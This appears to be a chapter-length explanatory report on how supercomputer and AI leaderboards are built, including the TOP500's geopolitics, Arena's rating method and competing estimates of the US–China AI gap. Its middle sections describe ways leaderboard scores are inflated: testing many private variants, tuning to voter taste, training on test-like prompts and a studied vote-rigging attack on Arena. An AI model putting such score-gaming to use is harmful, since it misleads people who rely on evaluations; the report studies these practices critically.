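In July 2015, Obama signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative. Its best-known goal was an exascale system, which the order defined as a machine about 100 times as fast as a 10-petaflop/s system across a range of applications that the government needed. Defining the goal by applications was close to what PCAST had recommended. The order mentioned neither China nor the TOP500. Energy Department scientists had been holding meetings about exascale computing since 2007, so the plan cannot have started as a response to a Chinese machine, though Tianhe-2's two years in first place may have made the order easier to justify.

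TaihuLight had a clearer effect on the American exascale schedule. Early in 2016, eWeek's *U.S. Risks Losing Edge in HPC, Supercomputing, Report Says* put the first exascale machines at around 2020 and mentioned reports that the date might slip to 2023. That September, three months after TaihuLight's debut, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department convened experts to discuss China's progress, and the resulting report called for a surge in American investment. In December, the Energy Department's exascale project moved up the date for its first machine from 2023 to 2021.

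TaihuLight's rise to the top of the list is probably the strongest case of a ranking change moving American policy. But the experts were also reacting to China's ability to build a leading machine without American processors, and to Chinese teams' use of it for prize-winning science. A machine with the same HPL score and imported chips would have alarmed them less.

### China stops submitting

In June 2019 the Commerce Department added five more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, including the server maker Sugon, citing their work on exascale computers and its military uses. In April 2021 it added seven others, including the national supercomputing centres in Shenzhen and in Wuxi, which houses TaihuLight.

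By then China had probably become the first country to pass one exaflop/s. The Next Platform reported in 2021 that two Chinese machines had done so on HPL that March, a month before the new restrictions. Each used a different Chinese processor design. Their operators did not submit the results, which would have given China first place and the exascale milestone more than a year ahead of Frontier.

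Foreign laboratory heads who spoke to The Next Platform agreed that China had a political reason for keeping quiet but differed over what it was. Some thought it wanted a strategic advantage. Others suspected that it didn't want a title it might soon lose, since they expected Frontier on the list that November. A stranger theory was that China could make the ranking worthless by refusing to take part, because the United States could hardly claim dominance if its main competitor was absent.

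The most direct account came a year later, when a Chinese scientist involved in the work told the South China Morning Post, in *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*, that the country's institutions had "halted indefinitely" their submissions to the TOP500. The scientist blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, and the newspaper counted at least 12 Chinese supercomputing bodies on the American blacklist. This is a single anonymous source, but the explanation fits the dates better than fear of losing the title does. A submission names the processor, the network and the manufacturer, which is useful to officials drafting new export restrictions.

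China kept the machines only partly hidden. Teams using them described their calculations in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, and one paper, on simulating a quantum circuit, won in 2021. In The Next Platform's view, this gave the teams scientific credit without revealing the machines' specifications. Even so, someone at a Chinese centre had complained to the publication in April that so much engineering would go unrecognised abroad.

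The Reuters story in The Standard dates the halt to 2023, while the other reports describe machines missing from 2021. The dates could both be right if the most powerful systems disappeared first and ordinary commercial clusters kept appearing for a while.

In this episode, then, policy changed the ranking: American restrictions were part of the reason that China's best machines were missing from it.

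### LineShine and the wish for credit

China's silence ended in June 2026, when its LineShine supercomputer appeared in the ranking. Addison Snell, who heads the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he was not surprised by its speed, but was surprised that China would submit it "and want recognition for it". Other experts thought that China wanted credit for its chip design.

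The Shenzhen centre may also have had less to fear than others had in 2021. It had been on the Entity List for five years and had built LineShine from Chinese processors, memory and networks, so the United States had few parts left to deny it. If so, the sanctions first made Chinese centres secretive, then removed much of the reason for secrecy by forcing them to do without American parts.

Chinese state media presented the result as a triumph over the restrictions. When LineShine kept its title in November, People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) recalled that in the 1980s China had to keep imported supercomputers in glass rooms to which foreign staff held the keys. It then described later "technological blockades" and presented LineShine as entirely self-reliant. In Global Times, Ma quoted an analyst who said LineShine proved the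 value of pursuing leading performance without high-end GPUs. Neither newspaper mentioned that the machine ranked only fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark, which is closer to AI work. *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026), published by Sun Yat-sen University, the chief designer's employer, included a photograph of her receiving the award in Hamburg.

LineShine is a small part of what China is building. By the end of September the country had 2,592 exaflop/s of "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning hardware for AI, up 146% in a year, according to an industry ministry official whom Ma cites. Chinese officials usually count this capacity at 16-bit precision. At that precision LineShine's peak is about 11 exaflop/s, less than half a percent of the total. The current five-year plan prioritizes AI capacity, which the TOP500 doesn't rank.

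American and European commentators read LineShine mainly as evidence about export controls, but drew opposite conclusions. In *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Ling, 2026), Dongarra said that China could develop technology as good as or better than what existed, despite the controls. Jimmy Goodrich told Reuters that China was hoping to convince the world that the controls were useless "by hoping we ignore the details". Those details probably include the missing AI chips, since the restrictions cover the tools for making them.

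Both can be right. LineShine's first place shows that controls did not stop a sanctioned centre from building the fastest machine for 64-bit arithmetic, but it is weak evidence of whether they are slowing China in AI. The fourth place is better evidence of that.

### When the United States ordered its next leader

The United States has lost first place five times since 2002. The dates when it announced the machines that regained the title help show how much those losses drove its purchases.

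| First place lost to | American machine that next took it | Machine announced |
|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, Japan, June 2002 | BlueGene/L, November 2004 | November 2001 |
| Tianhe-1A, China, November 2010 | Sequoia, June 2012 | February 2009 |
| Tianhe-2, China, June 2013 | Summit, June 2018 | November 2014 |
| Fugaku, Japan, June 2020 | Frontier, June 2022 | May 2019 |
| LineShine, China, June 2026 | None yet; Discovery is due in 2028 | October 2025 |

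Only Summit was ordered after the loss it reversed, and Oak Ridge would have needed a new machine by then anyway, because it replaces its largest computer roughly every five years. Even if Washington had ignored the TOP500, the United States would probably have regained first place on most of these occasions at about the same time. Frontier may be a partial exception, since it was part of the exascale programme that the Energy Department sped up after TaihuLight took first place.

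Discovery fits the usual pattern, since the Energy Department announced it eight months before LineShine appeared on the list. The day before the June list came out, President Trump signed an executive order meant to put the United States ahead of China, but it concerned quantum computing, not supercomputers. LineShine has so far prompted more argument about export controls than calls for a faster American supercomputer.

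## How an AI leaderboard produces a rank and how developers raise it

The HPL program could check LineShine's answer by putting it back into the equations. Most of what people ask of an AI model can't be checked this way, because there is no formula for the quality of, say, a cover letter. AI leaderboards deal with this in two ways. On voting sites, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Test sites use questions that have right answers and count how many a model gets right. Developers can raise both kinds of score without making a model much more capable.

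### From a vote to an Arena score

Arena, the best-known voting site, started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. In each "battle", a user types a prompt and votes on two anonymous answers before learning which models wrote them, according to Arena's *How It Works*.

A plain count of wins would favour a model that had mostly met weak opponents. Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that rates players from the results of paired contests. Each AI model gets a score, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

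P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning a battle. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Kimi K3's 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 on the front-end coding list gives about 57%, so voters would still prefer the American model's work in roughly three battles out of seven.

The fitting program looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. It can rate two models relative to each other even if they never competed directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A's score is 200 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of its battles with C.

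Only differences between scores have meaning, so Arena set the scale by giving an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a fixed score of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). Arena also counted every win or loss as two results, and every tie as one win and one loss.

Chance affects every score. For a model that wins about half its battles against opponents whose scores are well established, the standard error is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each rank, meaning the best and worst places the model could hold given the confidence intervals of all the scores. The raw rank has no ties, but a model ranked first can have a spread that runs down to third or fourth.

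The method also assumes that the contest stays the same over time, as it does in chess, but Arena's contest changes. By April 2025, Arena had stopped including 205 of its 243 public models in battles, although it officially listed only 47 models as retired. A retired model's score is based on prompts from when it was active, and that score still affects the ratings of the models it played.

### Question sets and composite indices

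On a test site, the organisers write or collect a fixed set of questions, run every model on them, and report the percentage correct. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, is one of the older examples. ArenaHard combines the two kinds of leaderboard. It consists of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's users submitted, and another AI model judges the answers in place of voters.

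Chance also affects a model's rank. On a 500-question test, a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two models is too small to show which is better.

A composite index combines several tests into one number, and whoever builds it must decide how much each test counts. Suppose one model scores 80 on coding and 60 on mathematics, and another scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, the second model leads 72.5 to 70. If coding counts double, the first leads about 73 to 72.

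The definition of each component can matter as much as its weight. Since June 2026 Arena has ranked agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, using several signals from real sessions. One signal measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model whose commands never failed earned no credit. On 12 October Arena replaced it with a count of failures per command. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that many models shifted as a result, although no developer had changed a model. Two weeks earlier Arena had rewritten its measure of how well agents take correction, for a similar reason. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists a further overhaul on 18 November, which regrouped the scores into six indexes and dropped one signal.

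### Testing many versions and publishing one

Before releasing a model, a developer usually has several candidate versions. Arena lets the developer enter them in battles under codenames and publishes a score only for a version the developer makes public.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure how common this was. The researchers combined records of about 2 million battles with a sample scraped from the site between January and March 2025. In that sample they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that read images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Many of them worked at Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting fewer battles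 than its rivals.

Picking the best of several scores raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is the version's true score plus or minus some luck, and the highest probably had good luck. If scores are normally distributed, the expected maximum of 10 is about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. The next table applies this to identical versions, using the standard errors given above.

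| Versions tested | Expected maximum, in standard deviations above average | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues got much larger gains when they simulated the practice. They report that testing 10 variants added about 100 points to the best score, but elsewhere in the same paper they report a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants. The assumed spread of scores must differ between the two figures, because the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

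Arena objected to this in its reply, saying that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary variance. Arena's own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so Arena's estimate looks about right for the gain from luck alone.

Versions of a model are rarely identical, and Singh and colleagues tested both identical and different versions on Arena. They first submitted Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

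Arena replied that the 17-point gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped. The gap was noise, but that hardly rebuts the paper, since a developer who may discard the lower-scoring copy benefits from noise. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is harder to attribute to chance. If Arena's intervals are the usual 95% ones, that gap is a little over twice its standard error.

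The effect of luck on a model's score fades as new votes come in after release, but the effect of a real difference between versions lasts. The two sides disagree most about these lasting gains. Arena holds that helping a company find its best version is good, and that any lasting gain has to come from a better model. Singh and colleagues reply in effect that "better" here means better liked by Arena's voters. They also ran a simulation in which a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because its developer could test many versions, while the stronger family's developer could enter only one.

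### Tuning a model to voters' taste

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put the model in second place. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that wrote long, chatty answers with plenty of emojis. About a week later, Arena added the version that people could download, and it ranked 32nd.

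Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised to suit human preferences. It published more than 2,000 of that version's battles so people could see what voters had chosen.

The thirty-place drop overstates the loss of ability, because scores in the middle of the list are so close together that a moderate drop in score lowers a model by many ranks. Still, Meta had two versions of one model on the same site in the same month, and they differed mainly in how they talked to people, so comparing them gives better evidence about tuning than a simulation does.

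Pleasing users is a legitimate aim for a chatbot, but the score misleads when people treat it as a measure of general ability, or of a country's general ability. Arena has tried to separate ability from style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry fit for features such as an answer's length and formatting, so that they affect the scores less. The adjustment covers only features that someone has thought of and measured, and it does not transfer well between kinds of task. In August 2025 Arena found that style had different effects on its search leaderboard and returned to the method without style terms there while it studied them.

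Arena's voters are not representative of the world's population either, and lean towards software developers. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The mix of languages has also varied widely. Chinese prompts made up 5–7% of the total in 2023, 16.4% in March 2024 and 6.2% in January 2025, while the Russian share rose from 1% to 15.7% between April 2023 and December 2024. A model that is strong in Chinese could therefore have moved up or down the leaderboard over those months without changing.

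### Training on the test

The most direct distortion on leaderboards based on test scores is contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. This probably happened with the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest on which DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored almost the same. Its questions and answers were online soon after the contest. In 2025 MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions before the problems can reach their training data, reported strong signs of contamination. Government testers who assess Chinese models use some held-out questions for this reason.

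LMArena argued that no model could plan for the questions it would face on Arena because users keep writing new ones. It put the share of fresh prompts at around 70% a month, which leaves around 30% that are not fresh. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting close paraphrases.

They then tested how much a developer could gain from old prompts. They took one small model and trained three copies of it, with everything the same except the share of Arena conversations in the training data. A judge model compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 ArenaHard prompts:

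| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In the Arena formula, raising a win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the result does not carry over to Arena. That is a fair reason to doubt that the gain on Arena would be as large. Some of the improvement may also be ordinary learning, since the copies with more Arena data had seen more of the open-ended requests people send to chatbots. The last column is more telling, because the copies that did much better on Arena-style prompts did slightly worse on general knowledge.

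The copies learned from prompts like those in the test, and not necessarily from the test itself, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. But it has much the same effect on a leaderboard, and some developers are better placed to benefit. A company that hosts its own model for Arena sees every prompt sent to it. If another firm hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for the data and can get only 20% of it.

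Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. It also disputed the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models, putting their share at 40.9%. Most of that gap arises because the paper counted fully open-source models separately from open-weight ones, and its shares for the two add up to 38.6%.

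All four those companies are American, so if access to the data did raise scores in early 2025, it would have made the American lead over Chinese models look somewhat larger than it was.

### Rigged votes and near-ties

Anyone can vote on Arena, including people who want to cheat. Arena hides the models' names, but a cheat can often recognise a model from its writing or from a hidden pattern its developer has put there. The obvious method is to vote for the favoured model whenever it appears. This is slow. When the site had over 190 models, each appeared in only about 1% of battles.

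*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a faster way, which is to vote in every battle. All the scores are calculated together, so a vote between two other models can still change the favourite's rank. A vote against a close rival lowers the rival's score, and a vote for a model that the favourite has often beaten makes those wins count for more. The researchers added rigged votes to a stored set of about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred could raise a model's rank. They did not test this on the live site, and they do not show that any company or government has done it. In September 2025, Arena began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal patterns, which should make such an attack harder.

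A few honest votes can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would need to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, removed them and recalculated all the scores. On one set of Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes put a different model first. In a set of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two votes.

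This is a worst case, since removing a few votes at random would almost never change which model ranks first. The result means that the top two models were practically tied. The top ranking on MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written prompts, was much harder to overturn.

### What Arena changed and who pays for it

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every version a developer tests and set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Arena did neither. It said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year.

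The leaderboard's operator did promise to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025 it introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that had been through anonymous testing. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the released version. Waiting for new votes corrects lucky scores fairly well, but it does nothing about models tuned to voters' tastes, because the new voters have the same tastes.

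Arena has continued to correct biases as it finds them. In spring 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. It found that voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It adjusted the fit for both biases before counting the votes in May.

Arena has become a large business that sells to the companies it ranks. It incorporated in April 2025, and that September it launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other firms detailed analysis of how models perform with its users. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $30 million in December and $100 million by June 2026, though customers pay for what they use, without annual commitments. The only other start-up with a similar crowd-voting site closed in March.

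LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* reports that the company raised a $100 million seed round in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led that round. Lightspeed is also an investor in Anthropic, and Khosla in OpenAI.

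There is no evidence that paying Arena has raised a model's rank, and blind voting makes it difficult to favour a customer directly. The greater risk is that Arena could favour customers through its rules, because it decides how many versions a developer may test, how often each model appears, and which scores it publishes. Its largest customers have an interest in all of those decisions.

A newer problem is that a leaderboard entry is now a model run in a particular way. Developers offer the same model at several levels of effort, and a higher level uses more computing on each answer. In late 2026 many of Arena's entries carry a suffix such as "high" or "max", and some also name the software the model runs in. In July Arena renamed Kimi K3 on its agent leaderboard to show that it had been running at the "max" level. A company can enter its model at the highest level and then advertise the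 rank for a product that most customers use at a lower one.

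## How the gap between American and Chinese AI is calculated

In March 2026 the top American model on Arena was 39 points ahead of the top Chinese one. Stanford HAI expressed this as a 2.7% lead and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". On 1 May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the newest model from China's DeepSeek eight months behind. In October Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, calculated a gap of 3%. The same month Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, put the best Chinese model 12 points behind the leader on its index, after finding a gap of only 3 points with its previous method.

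These numbers measure different things, and no formula converts one into another. The methods matter because newspapers and officials quote all of them as "the gap".

### Percentages of a score

Stanford HAI's figure compares the Arena scores of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464), from the Chinese company ByteDance. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower score. By Arena's formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model's answer 55.6% of the time.

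The percentage depends on the starting point of Arena's scale, which is arbitrary. If Arena had added 1,000 to every score, the two models would have scored 2,503 and 2,464, and the gap would have been 1.6%. If it had subtracted 1,000, the gap would have been 8.4%. In either case, voters would still have preferred Claude 55.6% of the time.

Even on a single scale, the percentage gap depends on which score is the denominator. Stanford HAI reports the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The lead was 49 points, which is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower.

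The 55.6% supports the view that Arena voters saw the two models as close. It is much weaker evidence that the models were close in "AI performance", and Stanford HAI itself warned that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Press coverage mostly left out these limits. The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, did not mention the voters, and six months later China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeated the 2.7% without mentioning Arena.

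Bloomberg Intelligence takes its percentages from LiveBench, a site that scores models on a set of questions and tasks. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that, by Bloomberg's count, the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), gives scores of 81.1 for DeepSeek and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model.

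LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so a percentage gap makes more sense here than on Arena, but its size depends on whether it is calculated from marks earned or marks lost. DeepSeek earned 2.8% fewer marks than Anthropic and lost 14% more (18.9 against 16.6). Because the method compares one model from each country, a single release can move the national figure by several percentage points. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese when the gap stood at 3%. Bloomberg analyst Robert Lea cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

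The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Later that month, Artificial Analysis ran a newer build of V4.1 Flash on its revised index, where it scored 32 and the leader scored 58. That is a shortfall of 45%, compared with 3% on LiveBench.

### CAISI's exam model

CAISI, part of the American standards agency NIST, has an official mandate to measure the gap. America's AI Action Plan, released by the White House in July 2025, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI must also assess the adoption of foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

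In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. To combine many benchmarks into one number it used item response theory (IRT), a method from exam statistics that estimates test takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. Each AI model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher. Arena scores use the same formula, with a rival model in place of the question. A program then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded right and wrong answers.

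IRT is useful because models are rarely run on the same tests. A plain average would favour a model tested only on easy ones, whereas IRT accounts for how other models did on each question. CAISI's fit covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and the benchmarks equally within each domain.

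CAISI then stretched the abilities onto a scale on which 200 points mean threefold odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model with a 75% chance has odds of 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1260 ± 28 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3 to the power of 2.3 is about 12.5. GPT-5.5 therefore had roughly twelve times V4's odds on a given task. (CAISI seems to have rounded. In a later report it equates 400 points with tenfold odds, which would make the difference fourteenfold.)

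If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is 460 ± 40, or between ten and sixteen times the odds. That range includes only the uncertainty of the fit, and choosing different benchmarks could change the result much more.

Twelvefold odds look very different on easy and hard questions:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance at 12.5 times the odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|
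| 90% | 99% | 9 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |

On a test that V4 has nearly mastered, then, the same difference in ability almost disappears. Testers call such a test saturated.

To convert points to months, CAISI looked for the American model that V4 most resembled, which was GPT-5, released by OpenAI about eight months earlier. If GPT-5's score is about 800 points, the American frontier rose about 460 points in those eight months, or more than 50 a month. An error of 28 points in V4's score would then change the estimated gap by only about half a month.

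### Where the eight months come from

CAISI published scores on nine of the benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, is useful as a third column because its overall score of 749 was close to V4's.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 90% |
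| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad and research-level science | 79% | 74% | 74% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing problems in public software | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Rewriting a tool in another programming language | 78% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% | no result |
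| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% | 32% |

The gap averages 2 points on the three mathematics tests and ranges from 33 to 39 points on the last three rows of the table. A report covering only the first six benchmarks would show V4 an average of 4 points behind, compared with 14 across all nine. If each domain counts equally, as in CAISI's fit, the average gap is 20 points, because abstract reasoning and cyber each carry a fifth of the weight although each has only one test in the table.

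DeepSeek had reported results on benchmarks it chose itself, and on these V4 looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Those models were about two months old, which suggests a gap of about two months, compared with CAISI's eight. The choice of tests therefore accounts for about six months, or three quarters, of CAISI's gap.

Contamination may not explain why V4 did much worse on the two tests whose questions DeepSeek should not have seen. GPT-5.4 mini, in the last column, trails GPT-5.5 by 8 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 37 on PortBench, almost exactly as V4 does. PortBench may simply separate strong models from middling ones better, whoever made them. The widest gap is on the hacking challenges, which are public, though CAISI had to estimate V4's score there from a subset of the tasks.

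A single ability number can also hide differences between domains. Under the IRT model, GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly should be twelve times V4's on every question. The odds ratios calculated directly from the test scores are about 5 for the hacking challenges, 1.5 for SWE-Bench Verified and 1 for PUMaC. Some shrinkage is expected, because mixing very easy and very hard questions in one test brings the ratio closer to 1. But the spread from 1 to 5 suggests that V4 is closer to the frontier in some domains than in others.

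### A government that grades its rivals

Outsiders can't check PortBench, a benchmark CAISI built, because CAISI keeps it private and had not published a full description as of May. PortBench also gives partial credit, and CAISI did not explain how it fits those scores into a statistical model that treats each answer as right or wrong. Keeping the benchmark private does guard against contamination. Results on ARC-AGI-2, which the independent ARC Prize Foundation runs, also broadly agree with CAISI's.

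A second objection is that CAISI has a political stake in the results of its evaluations. NIST describes CAISI as part of its effort to secure and advance American leadership in AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

CAISI compared V4's cost with that of only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, after excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (the unit of text by which developers bill). V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, costing between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer choosing between V4 and a leading American model would want another comparison. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) had found that V4 and two other Chinese open-weight models offered intelligence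 comparable to leading proprietary models at between half and one-sixth of the price. CAISI would presumably reply that its own tests put V4 level with GPT-5.4 mini and not with the leaders, so the dispute over cost is mostly about capability.

CAISI has two good defenses of its evaluation's fairness. It fixed its suite of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose tests because V4 did badly on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond to show that it was running the model properly. That check is better evidence for question answering than for long tasks with tools, where the surrounding software and the token budget matter more. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' for similar reasons.

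The agency's cost findings also suggest that it was not only looking for good news about American AI. In September 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but seven months later it reported that DeepSeek was mostly cheaper.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability near that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That makes the overall lag six months, two months shorter than V4's. Part of the change may come from the test suite, because none of the 15 benchmarks that CAISI describes in July tests abstract reasoning, where V4 had been far behind. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, slightly below V4.

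The report also shows how much test conditions matter. For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which asks for an explanation, a short answer and a statement of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it, a bigger drop than the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 in mathematics.

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) support CAISI's finding on cyber. According to Clark in *Import AI 465*, AISI ran 70 narrow hacking tests and also found GLM-5.2 closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap was wider on a simulated attack with many steps, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI has no instruction to promote American AI, although Britain is an American ally.

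### Counting the lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a percentage because it does not depend on where a scale starts, but calculating it still requires rules about what counts as catching up.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher. The lag is the time since that date. Through December 2025 it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months.

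Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a new Chinese model catches up with a later American one, and then it drops. It peaked at 14 months because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. CAISI compares a Chinese model with American ones at about the time of its release, when the lag is shortest. A lag of six months at the release of GLM-5.2 and an average lag of seven months over all days are therefore closer than they look, and might even describe the same situation.

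Small choices of method can shift the measured gap by months. Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, and OpenAI's o3, released in April, scored 146.8. China therefore did not count as having caught up with o3, and the lag in mid-December was eight months. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, Qwen3-Max would have matched o3 and the lag would have been two or three months shorter. Qwen3-Max's score was uncertain by several points in each direction.

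In a later analysis, with data from January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag between open-weight and closed models. This roughly matches a comparison of Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. The average lag was four months. Epoch AI counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled datasets, meaning that the closed one was not significantly better. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the same data gave six months. Under the 5% rule, noisier scores shorten the measured lag because they make it harder to show that the closed model is ahead.

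Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) estimates that the American lead had shrunk from over a year to less than three months, which is shorter than any gap Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025. The Artificial Analysis index then consisted of seven public tests, including one of school competition mathematics. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that the gap had been two to three months since DeepSeek's breakthrough, but the newspaper gives no method for this estimate.

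### How a new version of an index moved the gap

Artificial Analysis released at least three new versions of its Intelligence Index in September and October 2026, and described what happened to the gap between American and Chinese models in its notes on the last one. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% to prevent gaming and dropped GPQA-Diamond because models had saturated it.

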